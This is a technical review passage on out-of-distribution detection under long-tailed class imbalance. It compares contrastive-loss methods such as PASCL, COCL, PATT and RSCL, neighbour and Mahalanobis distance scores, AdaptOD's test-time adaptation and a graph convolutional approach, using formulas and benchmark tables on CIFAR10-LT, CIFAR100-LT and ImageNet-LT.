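The loss takes each image in turn as an anchor and compares it with others in its batch, the group of images the network processes in one training step. A small additional network turns the features of an image x into a vector z(x) of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors measures their similarity, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The loss for the anchor x is

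$$\mathcal{L}_c(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\log\frac{\exp(z(x)\cdot z(p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(x)}\exp(z(x)\cdot z(a)/\tau)}$$

P(x) is the set of positives, which are the other images of the anchor's class, and |P(x)| is their number. A(x) is the set of all images that the loss compares with the anchor, including the positives. Training can lower the loss by pulling the positives closer to the anchor or by pushing the rest of the images in A(x) away.

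The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. PASCL uses 0.1, so a rise of 0.1 in similarity multiplies an image's term by about 2.7. Suppose the anchor is a truck, and its batch contains one other truck with a similarity of 0.8 and 100 outliers with a similarity of 0.3. The fraction is then 0.60 and the loss is 0.52. Adding one outlier with a similarity of 0.8 lowers the fraction to 0.37 and raises the loss to 0.98. This outlier adds more to the denominator than the other 100 together, so training pushes it away most strongly.

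The plain version of the loss treats all classes alike. Wang and colleagues added it to outlier exposure (OE) in two forms, one that excluded the outliers and one that treated them as an extra class. The two forms performed almost equally well, and with SVHN as the novel data, their AUROCs were 95.30 and 95.34 respectively on CIFAR10-LT, and 78.01 and 78.05 on CIFAR100-LT.

### PASCL's two changes

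PASCL stands for partial and asymmetric supervised contrastive learning. "Partial" means that the loss leaves out the head classes. Head-class images and outliers make up most of the training data, so Wang and colleagues expected that a loss over all classes would mainly separate those two groups, which are already fairly distinct. "Asymmetric" means that outliers appear in A(x) but are never anchors. The loss pushes rare-class images away from outliers but doesn't pull the outliers together, because there is no reason to expect varied web images to form one cluster. The full training loss is the OE loss plus 0.1 times the contrastive loss.

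The table gives the AUROC on SVHN for each combination, as the mean and standard deviation of six training runs:

| Contrastive loss added to OE | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.10 ± 1.01 | 77.61 ± 3.26 |
| Plain | 95.34 ± 1.58 | 78.05 ± 2.12 |
| Tail classes and outliers only | 95.01 ± 1.25 | 79.46 ± 1.83 |
| Outliers not pulled together | 94.91 ± 1.43 | 79.54 ± 2.38 |
| Both changes | 96.63 ± 0.90 | 80.19 ± 2.19 |

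On CIFAR10-LT, the plain loss gains 0.24 points, far less than the variation between runs. With both changes, it gains 1.53 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so this gain is probably real. Neither change helps by itself. On CIFAR100-LT, either change alone gives most of the gain, but the runs vary so much that the 2.58-point gain from both changes is only 1.6 standard errors.

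On CIFAR10-LT, PASCL beats OE by 1.22 points on average and on every novel test set, from 0.57 points on Textures to 1.82 on LSUN. Its average gain on CIFAR100-LT is 0.41 points, but this comes entirely from SVHN. In the figures for each test set that He and colleagues reprint, a loss of 0.70 points on Textures cancels the gains of 0.09 to 0.22 on each of the other four sets.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of classes counted as tail. On CIFAR10-LT, the average AUROC was 91.10 when the loss included only the rarest half of the classes, 90.44 with the rarest 60%, and 89.73 with all of them. OE scored 89.45 in the same test. Leaving out the head classes therefore accounts for most of the improvement on this dataset. On CIFAR100-LT, all settings scored within one point of each other.

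### A second branch for classification

Much of PASCL's improvement in accuracy comes from a second copy of the batch normalisation layers and the final classification layer, which is trained without comparing pairs of samples. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's features by their mean and spread over a batch. When every training batch includes outliers, these statistics no longer match those of known images alone. To correct for this, PASCL freezes the rest of the network and trains the copy for three epochs on known images only, with logit adjustment.

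At test time, each image passes through the network twice. The main branch produces the OOD score and the second branch predicts the class, so the second branch can't affect AUROC. The second branch adds only 0.3% to the size of the model, but it raises accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 41.32% to 45.49%. OE's accuracy is 37.60%, so more than half of PASCL's accuracy gain over OE comes from the second branch.

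### Too few rare images in a batch

A contrastive loss can pull two trucks together only when both are in the same batch. A random batch of 256 known images from CIFAR10-LT contains on average one truck and about 17 images from the other tail classes. A truck has no other truck in its batch about 36% of the time. An image from one of the smallest CIFAR100-LT classes, which have five images each, has no other image of its class in its batch about 91% of the time.

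Contrastive training usually puts two altered copies of each image in the batch, so even the only truck in a batch has a positive. But the copy provides no information about other trucks. A larger batch would supply more pairs but wouldn't solve this problem, because the 1,225 different pairs of trucks in CIFAR10-LT all come from the same 50 photographs.

Miao and colleagues argue that PASCL often fails to separate rare classes from outliers for this reason. Their method, COCL, gives each tail class a prototype, a learned vector that is available in every batch. For an image x from a tail class, the loss is

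$$\mathcal{L}_t(x) = -\log\frac{\exp(z(x)\cdot m_x/t)}{\sum_{m\in M}\exp(z(x)\cdot m/t)+\sum_{o\in O}\exp(z(x)\cdot z(o)/t)}$$

where $m_x$ is the prototype of the image's own class, M is the set of all tail prototypes, O is the set of outliers in the batch and t is the temperature. The published equation omits the minus sign, without which training would push images away from their own prototypes.

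Each truck moves the truck prototype a little during training, so the prototype carries information from earlier batches. Using prototypes also makes the loss less of a comparison between samples, because it no longer compares trucks with each other. The prototypes act much like the weights of an ordinary classification layer. Only the outliers still enter the loss as individual samples.

A separate loss deals with novel images that resemble head classes. It takes an outlier x as the anchor, the most distant outlier in the batch as the positive $x^p$, and a random head-class image as the negative $x^n$:

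$$\mathcal{L}_h(x) = \max\left(0,\ \|z(x)-z(x^p)\|^2-\|z(x)-z(x^n)\|^2+\text{margin}\right)$$

The loss is zero when the head-class image is farther from the anchor than the most distant outlier is, by at least the margin. Unlike PASCL, COCL therefore pulls outliers together, which fits its use of a single outlier class.

The last part of COCL, the frequency correction at test time, involves no comparisons. The table shows the AUROC with different parts in place:

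| Version | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class alone | 89.91 | 73.56 | 68.67 |
| With tail prototypes | 91.23 | 75.14 | 70.08 |
| With head-class margin loss | 91.08 | 74.70 | 69.64 |
| With both losses | 91.74 | 76.09 | 70.78 |
| With frequency correction only | 92.06 | 75.51 | 70.37 |
| Full COCL | 93.28 | 78.25 | 71.85 |

Together, the two losses add 1.8 to 2.5 points, about as much as the frequency correction does. They still add 1.2 to 2.7 points to a detector that already has the correction, so the benefits overlap only partly.

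The losses barely improve classification accuracy on tail classes. On CIFAR100-LT, they raise it by less than two points, while the correction alone more than doubles it. Full COCL improves detection mainly for tail classes, whose AUROC on CIFAR10-LT rises from 84.84 to 91.91, compared with 95.79 to 96.34 for head classes.

TSCL, an earlier method by Shuai Feng and Chongjun Wang, also combines an outlier class with tail prototypes. It creates the prototypes by passing the classifier's weights for the tail classes through a small network, and uses them alongside the real images in a supervised contrastive loss. When Feng and colleagues reran TSCL, it scored 92.06 on CIFAR10-LT, 74.08 on CIFAR100-LT and 75.04 on ImageNet-LT.

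### Replacing sampled pairs with a distribution

PATT, by He and colleagues, avoids the shortage of pairs by modelling where the features of each class lie. It describes each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The distribution has a mean direction μ and a concentration κ, and its density at a unit vector z is

$$f(z) = Z(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot z)$$

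where Z(κ) makes the total probability equal 1. A larger κ means that the features lie closer to the mean direction. All the classes together form a mixture of such distributions, weighted by the class shares π.

In principle, the method could draw any number of artificial trucks from the truck distribution and compare the anchor with each of them. It doesn't need to draw any, because the average over infinitely many has an exact formula. For features z′ from class j,

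$$E_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(z(x)\cdot z'/\tau)\right] = \frac{Z(\kappa_j)}{Z\left(\|\kappa_j\mu_j+z(x)/\tau\|\right)}$$

The formula works because multiplying the density by the exponential produces another von Mises–Fisher shape, with a different direction and concentration. The contrastive loss for an anchor of class y then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log\frac{\pi_y E_y(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j E_j(x)}$$

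so every anchor is compared with every class, whichever images happen to be in the batch.

He and colleagues chose this distribution over a Gaussian because a Gaussian also needs a full covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, and 50 photographs of trucks are too few to estimate one. A mean direction and a single concentration are easier to estimate, but they still depend on the same 50 photographs. If these show trucks from unusual angles, the infinitely many artificial trucks will have the same bias. Using a single concentration also assumes that trucks vary equally in all directions around the mean.

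PATT's contrastive loss involves only known classes, so unlike PASCL's, it doesn't push trucks away from outliers. PATT uses outliers in a separate OE term and applies logit adjustment with a temperature during training. At test time, it strengthens the features that matter most for rare classes and weakens those associated with outliers before computing an energy score.

In the component tests, the versions without the distribution use the ordinary loss over sampled pairs, which allows a direct comparison. The AUROCs are:

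| Version | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled pairs | 71.21 | 71.70 | 67.87 |
| Distribution | 74.10 | 74.43 | 68.39 |
| Sampled pairs, logit adjustment | 84.70 | 72.10 | 72.74 |
| Distribution, logit adjustment | 91.06 | 75.48 | 73.77 |
| Full PATT | 91.62 | 76.25 | 74.13 |

The distribution outperforms sampled pairs in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 6.4 points. However, the largest gains are on CIFAR10-LT, where the baseline's AUROC is suspiciously low. At 71.21, it is more than 18 points below that of ordinary OE and slightly below that of a softmax classifier trained without outliers. Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing a poorly set-up baseline.

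PATT's lead over PASCL on CIFAR100-LT also depends heavily on one test set. The lead averages 2.9 points across all six sets, but it is 10.0 on SVHN and averages only 1.5 on the other five.

### RSCL's temperatures and choice of outliers

RSCL, which Feng and colleagues released in 2025 and published in CVPR Findings in 2026, starts with an outlier class and two contrastive losses. The tail loss uses tail-class images and prototypes as anchors and pushes them away from outliers. The head loss uses outliers as anchors, pulls them towards the outlier-class prototype and pushes them away from head-class images. RSCL then adds a separate temperature for each class and a procedure for choosing outliers.

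For class c at epoch e out of a total of E, the temperature is

$$\hat{\tau}_c = \tau\left[1-\sqrt{e/E}\,\sqrt{\hat{n}_c}\right]$$

where $\hat{n}_c$ is the class size divided by the square root of the sum of all squared class sizes. Every class starts at τ = 0.1. By the end of training on CIFAR10-LT, the temperature is 0.011 for airplanes, 0.068 for deer and 0.091 for trucks. The adjustment thus affects common classes far more than rare ones.

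The low temperature in the head loss strongly penalizes outliers that resemble airplanes. By the last epoch, an airplane with a similarity of 0.11 to an outlier contributes more to the denominator than a perfectly matching outlier prototype. The loss stays low only if outliers have almost no similarity to airplanes.

Lower temperatures can weaken the pull within tail classes, although Feng and colleagues say they strengthen it. The tail loss uses the class temperature for pairs of tail images and keeps 0.1 for outliers. In the earlier example with two trucks and 100 outliers, lowering the trucks' temperature to 0.091 raises the fraction from 0.60 to 0.77, although no image has moved. This brings the loss closer to its minimum and weakens the pull between the trucks by about 36%.

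Removing the square roots from the temperature formula lowers the AUROC from 93.46 to 92.15 on CIFAR10-LT and from 76.11 to 75.05 on CIFAR100-LT. The CIFAR100-LT result is slightly below the 75.29 that RSCL reaches with no temperature adjustment.

RSCL ranks candidate outliers by tail-class probability and divides them into thirds, with tail-like outliers at the top, neutral ones in the middle and head-like ones at the bottom. Each ranking covers three times as many candidates as a training step needs. Training uses a mixture of all three groups for the first three quarters of the epochs, then neutral outliers alone.

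The preprint's formula for the ranking score doesn't match this description. It is

$$S(x) = 1-\sum_{n\in\text{head}}\log p_n(x)$$

whereas the text defines the score as the total probability of the tail classes. Removing the logarithm would make the two agree, because the probabilities of all known classes add up to 1. The difference matters, as an example with four head classes and six tail classes shows. Suppose the network gives one outlier a probability of 99.1% for airplane and 0.1% for each other class, and gives another outlier 10% for every class. The tail classes receive 0.6% for the airplane-like outlier and 60% for the other. But the printed formula gives scores of 21.7 and 10.2, so it ranks the airplane-like outlier as the more tail-like of the two. The logarithm is probably a misprint. The supplement to the published version describes the same three groups and refers to the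 equation by number without restating it.

The component tests on CIFAR100-LT show where RSCL's improvement comes from. FPR95 counts OOD samples as positive.

| Added to the outlier class | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.93 | 64.90 | 39.94 |
| Both contrastive losses, plain | 74.15 | 65.81 | 40.11 |
| Both losses, chosen outliers | 75.29 | 63.33 | 41.70 |
| Both losses, class temperatures | 75.23 | 64.88 | 42.05 |
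| Tail loss, chosen outliers, class temperatures | 74.87 | 63.63 | 40.25 |
| Head loss, chosen outliers, class temperatures | 75.06 | 64.57 | 43.02 |
| Everything | 76.11 | 62.86 | 42.81 |

The plain losses raise AUROC by 0.22 points, less than the full method's standard deviation of 0.34, and worsen FPR95 by 0.91 points. Nearly all of the total gain of 2.18 points appears only after adding class temperatures and chosen outliers.

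The full method's score may also be slightly optimistic. Feng and colleagues tried 18 combinations of loss weights and measured FPR95 on the six novel test sets. Their default combination has the lowest FPR95 of the 18, at 62.86%. The median is about 64.3%, close to the 64.90% reached with the outlier class alone. If they used these results to choose the weights, the test data influenced the method.

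RSCL's advantage also shrinks when class sizes are less uneven. In the published supplement, Feng and colleagues report that its lead in AUROC over COCL falls from 1.43 points at ρ = 100 to 0.43 at ρ = 50 and 0.19 at ρ = 20. With the larger ResNet-34 network at ρ = 100, RSCL leads the next best method, TSCL, by 0.48 points.

### How much the comparisons contribute

RSCL's class temperatures exist only inside the contrastive losses, so any gain from them is evidence in favour of comparing samples. With temperatures but without chosen outliers, adding the losses to the outlier class raises AUROC by 1.30 points and leaves FPR95 unchanged. RSCL's other addition, choosing outliers, needs only the network's predictions for each candidate and would work just as well without contrastive losses, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it that way. A plain outlier class trained on the chosen outliers might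 score close to 75, in which case the comparisons would add about one point at most.

A later team reran PASCL and COCL, which provides a check on the original gains. The table shows how many points of AUROC the comparison losses add. It leaves out COCL's frequency correction.

| Losses | Trained by | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL, over OE | Wang and colleagues | 1.22 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
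| PASCL, over OE | Feng and colleagues | 1.92 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| COCL, over an outlier class | Miao and colleagues | 1.83 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| COCL, over an outlier class | Feng and colleagues | 1.75 | 2.17 | −3.51 |

COCL's gains in the reruns are measured against DAC's plain outlier class. On CIFAR100-LT, the gain falls to 0.75 points if the baseline is instead the outlier class from RSCL's component tests.

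The gains on CIFAR10-LT appear again in both reruns. On ImageNet-LT, PASCL's gain almost disappears and COCL falls behind DAC, although COCL is more accurate. The difference may be related to the number of examples per class. The rarest CIFAR10-LT class has 50 images, while the rarest classes in the other two datasets have only five, so comparing pairs seems to work most reliably when the rarest classes have more images. But CIFAR10-LT also has far fewer classes, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

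All of these tests use auxiliary outliers, so a contrastive loss could help only by giving the network another way to learn from the outliers. Peng and colleagues trained several methods on CIFAR10-LT without outliers and scored them all by energy. A plain classifier with logit adjustment reached an AUROC of 85.06, PASCL 87.08 and PATT 90.17. Without outliers, PASCL's loss can compare rare-class images only with each other, so its two-point lead over the plain classifier suggests that relations among known images help somewhat on their own. COCL scored only 76.38, probably because both its losses depend on outliers.

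PATT's result is harder to interpret because it scored 81.78 when Peng and colleagues included outliers, about ten points below the figure He and colleagues report. Its performance seems to depend strongly on details of the set-up. Peng and colleagues' efficiency scores also imply that PASCL took four to five times as long to train as the plain classifier, and PATT about 13 times as long.

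## Comparing a test input with stored examples or earlier inputs

Contrastive training compares images only while the network is learning. A detector can also make comparisons at test time, by measuring how far a new image lies from stored training images or by adjusting its scores based on the novel inputs it has already received. Long-tailed training data distort the measured distances, which depend on how many examples each class has.

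### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed the usual version of the neighbour score. It rescales the feature vector of every training image to length 1 and stores the results. For a test image with rescaled features z, the OOD score is the distance to the k-th closest stored vector:

$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

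The score requires no retraining or auxiliary outliers. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k values of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The rescaling is essential because known images tend to have longer feature vectors than novel ones. Without it, two known images can be far apart just because their vectors are long. On ImageNet, rescaling cut FPR95 by 61 points.

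The neighbour score works well on balanced data. With the same CIFAR-10 network, trained without outliers, it had an AUROC of 94.55, compared with 90.86 for the softmax score. Supervised contrastive training raised the neighbour score's AUROC to 97.93.

### How class size changes the distance

CIFAR10-LT has only 50 trucks, so the 50 nearest neighbours of a new truck are all trucks only if every stored truck is closer to it than any image from another class. At k = 51, at least one neighbour must come from another class. In CIFAR100-LT, 80 of the 100 classes have fewer than 200 images, so at k = 200 an image from any of these 80 must have neighbours from other classes. The k-th neighbour may still belong to the image's own class, but it is at least as far away as the neighbours from other classes. The score therefore depends partly on how close other classes are, not only on how well the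 image fits its own.

A smaller k avoids this problem but not a second one. Sun and colleagues treat the distance as an estimate of how densely known images surround z:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{d}}$$

Here n is the number of stored images, c is a constant and d is the number of dimensions in which the features vary. For a single class with $n_c$ images, solving for the distance gives

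$$r_k \propto \left(\frac{k}{n_c}\right)^{1/d}$$

Suppose airplanes and trucks form clusters of the same size and shape, but there are 100 times as many airplanes. In $d$ dimensions, the nearest-neighbor distance is then larger for a typical truck than for a typical airplane by a factor of $100^{1/d}$. That factor is 10 in two dimensions, 1.58 in ten and 1.10 in fifty.

The small factor in fifty dimensions doesn't reduce the problem, because all differences in density then produce small differences in distance. Whatever d is, a typical truck gets the same score as an input from the edge of the airplane cluster, where airplanes are 100 times sparser than usual. The neighbour score therefore depends on class frequency.

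*Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) uses low similarity to the nearest neighbours as a sign that a training image belongs to a rare class, whereas a neighbour-based detector treats it as a sign that an input is novel.

Removing stored examples equally from every class does much less harm. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, AUROC fell only from 90.91 to 90.55. The formula predicts this because k/n stays the same. However, the network had learned its features from the full dataset, which a network trained on long-tailed data can't do.

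There are several possible corrections:

- **A different k for each class.** Making k proportional to class size would equalise the distances. But if k is 100 for airplanes, it is 1 for trucks, and a single neighbour gives a very noisy estimate.
- **Neighbours within one class.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) defines a score from the distance to the k-th neighbour inside each class. It treats an input as novel if it is far from its closest class and not much farther from the others. A truck's neighbours are then always trucks, but its fifth-closest truck is still farther away than an airplane's fifth-closest airplane.
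- **Relative density.** The local outlier factor, an older method, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. A truck among sparsely scattered trucks would look normal. On balanced CIFAR-10 with contrastive features, Sun and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain distance, with an AUROC of 93.47 against 97.93.

No one seems to have published results for any of these on the three long-tailed benchmarks. The second and third need k to be smaller than the number of images in the rarest class, which is five on CIFAR100-LT.

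### Distance to a class average

The Mahalanobis score stores an average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class and finds the closest one:

$$M(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix S describes how features vary around their class averages. Its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. The classes usually share one matrix, which is an average of their own matrices $\Sigma_c$ weighted by class size:

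$$S = \sum_c P(c)\,\Sigma_c$$

In CIFAR10-LT, airplanes get 40% of the weight and trucks 0.4%. If trucks have a variance of 9 in some direction and every other class has a variance of 1, the shared variance in that direction is 1.03, whereas equal weights would make it 1.8. Differences in this direction, where trucks vary most, therefore count 1.7 times as much in the squared distance as they would with equal weights.

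Giving trucks their own matrix doesn't work either. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 directions around their average, so a matrix estimated from them for 512 features has no inverse.

The class averages are also less certain for rare classes. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by keeping a network fixed and redrawing its stored examples 200 times. They recorded how much each input's score fluctuated, using the plain distance to the nearest class average plus a penalty based on the overall average. Leaving out the penalty, they derive

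$$\text{std}[s(x)] \approx \frac{\sigma_c(u)}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

where $\sigma_c(u)$ is the spread of the closest class in the direction u from its average to the input. They tested the full formula on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven classes of 80 to 4,693 stored examples. It explained 92% of the variation in the measured fluctuations. When they replaced each class size with the mean size, it explained only 28%.

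If trucks and airplanes are equally spread out, the formula makes truck scores in CIFAR10-LT fluctuate ten times as much as airplane scores. If an airplane's score lies three standard deviations from the threshold, redrawing the examples would change its verdict about 0.1% of the time, compared with 38% for a truck whose score is the same distance from the threshold.

Random error in a class's average multiplies the expected squared distance of a new image by only $1 + 1/n_c$, an increase of 2% for trucks and 20% for a class with five images. Uncertain averages therefore can't explain much of the systematic rejection of trucks. Anudeep and Sundaresan point to the features of rare classes, which they argue are sparse, unevenly spread and biased towards the directions of common classes.

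### Three scores from the same networks

Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on each long-tailed dataset, then compared these distances with the softmax score, computing all three scores from the same features. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs accepted as ID when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

| Score | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC | CIFAR10-LT, FPR95 | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC | CIFAR100-LT, FPR95 | ImageNet-LT, AUROC | ImageNet-LT, FPR95 |
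|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.10 | 23.15 | 79.04 | 58.85 | 72.27 | 85.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.89 | 28.79 | 74.91 | 67.30 | 68.91 | 85.91 |
| k-th neighbour | 90.20 | 55.53 | 72.57 | 77.03 | 70.65 | 78.14 |

The softmax score has the highest AUROC on every dataset. The neighbour score comes last on both CIFAR sets, where its FPR95 is especially high. On ImageNet-LT it has the lowest FPR95, so it wrongly accepts fewer out-of-distribution images than softmax when the threshold accepts nearly all known images, despite its lower AUROC. Liu and colleagues also found that a Mahalanobis detector did worse than OE on CIFAR10-LT, with an FPR95 of 42.74 against 34.06.

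The evidence that the long tail causes the neighbour score's poor results is incomplete. Udayangani and colleagues report that this score reaches AUROCs of 94.82 on CIFAR-10 and 85.52 on CIFAR-100 after balanced training. Long-tailed training lowered these by 4.6 and 13.0 points. In the same experiments it lowered OE's AUROCs by 6.9 and 11.0 points, so the neighbour score isn't clearly more sensitive to the long tail than OE. The paper gives no result after balanced training for the softmax score of the pre-trained networks.

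The auxiliary outliers may explain part of the gap. Udayangani and colleagues used them for all their baselines, and training on outliers directly changes the softmax probabilities, whereas the neighbour score improves only if the features also change. Sun and colleagues trained without outliers, and the neighbour score performed better in their tests. Testing both scores with and without outliers, on balanced and long-tailed data, would show how much of the gap comes from the outliers and how much from class imbalance.

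The search also takes time. On the same graphics processor, the neighbour score needed 1.67 milliseconds per image and OE 0.11.

### Learning from inputs already judged novel

AdaptOD, the 2024 method by Miao and colleagues, needs no stored images at test time. It keeps one number $P_j$ for each known class $j$ and updates these numbers as test inputs arrive. $P_j$ measures how strongly the network associates novel inputs with class $j$.

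The method starts from the sum inside the energy score, $G(x) = \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, where $f_j(x)$ is the logit of class j. Familiar-looking inputs have a high sum. The steps are:

1. Before testing, set each $P_j$ to the average of $e^{f_j}$ over the auxiliary outliers.
2. Flag a test input as novel if G(x) is below $R = \mu - 3\sigma$, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of G over the known training images.
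3. If the input is flagged, update the averages with $P_j \leftarrow (M P_j + e^{f_j(x)})/(M+1)$, where M is the number of inputs flagged so far.
4. Score every input, flagged or not, with

$$G^P(x) = \sum_j \frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{1+P_j}$$

Suppose P is 9 for airplane and 1 for truck. A novel image has exponentials of 20 for airplane and 1 for truck, and a real truck has 1 and 12. Before the adjustment, the novel image looks more familiar than the truck, because its exponentials sum to 21 and the truck's sum to 13. After the adjustment, the novel image scores 20/10 + 1/2 = 2.5 and the truck scores 1/10 + 12/2 = 6.1. The adjustment works in the same direction as correcting for class frequencies, but it is based on novel inputs rather than training counts.

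Miao and colleagues added the adaptation to several trained detectors. The AUROCs are:

| Training method | CIFAR10-LT, before | CIFAR10-LT, after | CIFAR100-LT, before | CIFAR100-LT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 89.76 | 91.62 | 73.52 | 75.46 |
| EnergyOE | 91.92 | 93.36 | 76.40 | 79.40 |
| Balanced energy | 92.56 | 93.77 | 77.75 | 79.45 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 93.89 | 78.25 | 79.81 |
| AdaptOD's own loss | 92.77 | 94.69 | 77.92 | 81.93 |

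AdaptOD's loss also compares samples. It divides each image's exponentiated score for a class by the batch total for that class, and trains the model so that known images receive nearly all of the total and outliers almost none. Before adaptation, this loss beats EnergyOE by 0.85 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.52 on CIFAR100-LT. Both gains are smaller than those from the adaptation.

The adaptation also outperformed AUTO and AdaODD with every training method in the table. AUTO retrains the network during testing on labels it assigns itself. AdaODD updates a memory of known features and uses a neighbour distance. With AdaptOD's loss on CIFAR100-LT, AUTO reached 79.36 and AdaODD 80.26.

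The gains vary greatly across the six sets of novel images. For EnergyOE on CIFAR100-LT, adaptation raised AUROC from 61.15 to 70.42 when the novel images came from CIFAR-10, but only from 70.78 to 71.25 when they came from Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-10 accounts for about half of the average gain over the six sets.

These gains come from two changes, dividing by 1 + P and updating P. The published tables don't include a version that keeps P at its starting values, so some of the improvement may come from the outliers rather than the test inputs. Updating P does seem to help, because performance on CIFAR100-LT rose as Miao and colleagues supplied more correctly labelled novel images.

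### Early mistakes and the order of inputs

An ideal version of AdaptOD that updates P with the true novel inputs reached an AUROC of 83.60 on CIFAR100-LT, compared with 81.93 for AdaptOD itself and 77.92 without adaptation. The real filter therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain, and its mistakes account for the rest.

The filter can mistakenly flag a real truck with a low G, which raises P for trucks and makes later trucks look more novel. It also misses novel images that the network classifies as airplanes with high confidence, because their G is high. P then reflects the novel inputs that were easy to detect, which may differ from the ones that cause errors.

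The filter also depends on the scale of G. G is always positive because it is a sum of exponentials, but R is negative if σ is more than a third of μ. In that case the published rule would never flag anything, and P would stay at its starting values. Miao and colleagues found that results on CIFAR100-LT were stable when they replaced the 3 in the formula for R with values from 2.5 to 3.5.

Mistakes matter most early on. If M starts at zero, as its definition implies, the first flagged input completely replaces the starting values, but after 100 flagged inputs its weight is only 1%. Mistakes can't compound, because the filter uses the unadjusted G and a fixed R. AUTO lacks this protection because an error in its labels changes the network that assigns later labels.

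For the same reason, the order in which inputs arrive doesn't affect the final P, but it does affect their scores, because each input is scored using the current P. A plain average also adapts slowly. If a new type of novel input appears after 10,000 inputs have been flagged, another 10,000 of the new type must be flagged before it makes up half of P.

A bigger concern is how common novel inputs are. In the CIFAR tests, they make up between 36% and 78% of the images. Suppose the filter flags 60% of novel inputs and 2% of known ones. If half of all inputs are novel, only 3% of the flagged inputs are mistakes. If 1% are novel, as might happen in a clinic, 77% of the flagged inputs are mistakes. P then mainly describes known images that look unusual, many of them probably from rare classes. No published test of AdaptOD seems to cover such a low share of novel inputs.

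## A graph linking similar images: how it works and what it scored

A neighbour score measures how far a test image lies from stored images without changing the image's features. Udayangani and colleagues instead change the features with a graph convolutional network (GCN), which mixes the features of similar images. On CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, this gave a higher AUROC than any method described so far.

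### Building the graph

The features come from a backbone, a network already trained on other images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, it is a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. For ImageNet-LT, it is a larger ResNet50 trained with DINO, which needs no labels. Udayangani and colleagues argue that a backbone trained only on long-tailed data would be biased towards common classes, making its features a poor starting point for the graph.

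Both backbones were chosen to avoid overlap with the benchmark data, but it is doubtful that the DINO backbone does. The published DINO ResNet50 was trained without labels on the full ImageNet training set, so it has probably seen hundreds of images of each class that ImageNet-LT treats as rare.

The next step adapts the backbone to the new data. Its batch normalisation layers rescale each feature x using a stored mean μ and standard deviation s:

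$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stored values describe the old dataset. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 there, but has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the new data. The layer then outputs values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, when it should produce 0 and 1.

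To correct this, Udayangani and colleagues train only these layers for another 20 epochs on the new training data. They call the step Gaussianization, although matching a mean and a standard deviation doesn't make a distribution Gaussian. Batch normalisation layers usually also have a learned scale and shift, so the backbone may learn more from the new data than its mean and standard deviation.

The method then computes the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of training images, including the auxiliary outliers. It links each image to the k most similar ones, with k = 7 for the CIFAR sets and k = 2 for ImageNet-LT. Links work in both directions, so an image that is among the k most similar to many others has more than k links.

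Each truck image in CIFAR10-LT has 49 other truck images as possible neighbours. The rarest classes in CIFAR100-LT have only five images each, so at least three of the seven neighbours of any image in these classes must be outliers or members of other classes.

### The update rule

Each layer of the GCN applies the rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \phi\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

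H is a matrix with one row of features per image. Ã has a 1 wherever two images share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and it links every image to itself so that the image keeps some of its own features. D̃ lists how many links each image has. W contains learned weights, which are the same for all images, and φ is a simple non-linear function. For a single image i, the rule becomes

$$h_i' = \phi\left(\sum_j \frac{h_j W}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\right)$$

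where the sum covers i and its neighbours, and d is an image's number of links, including the one to itself. If every image has seven neighbours, each d is 8 and the rule takes a plain average of eight images before applying W and φ. A neighbour with 32 links would count only half as much, with a weight of 1/16 instead of 1/8.

The network learns W but not the links or their weights, so it can't learn to ignore an unsuitable neighbour. Udayangani and colleagues use three layers, so an image's features can depend on images up to three links away. With seven links per image and no shared neighbours, three links would reach 301 other images.

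A classifier turns the mixed features into class probabilities. Training uses the OE loss with λ = 0.5 and the KL(p‖u) form of the outlier term, and the OOD score is the maximum softmax probability. Removing the outlier term (λ = 0) but keeping the outliers in the graph lowered AUROC on CIFAR10-LT only from 97.42 to 96.95.

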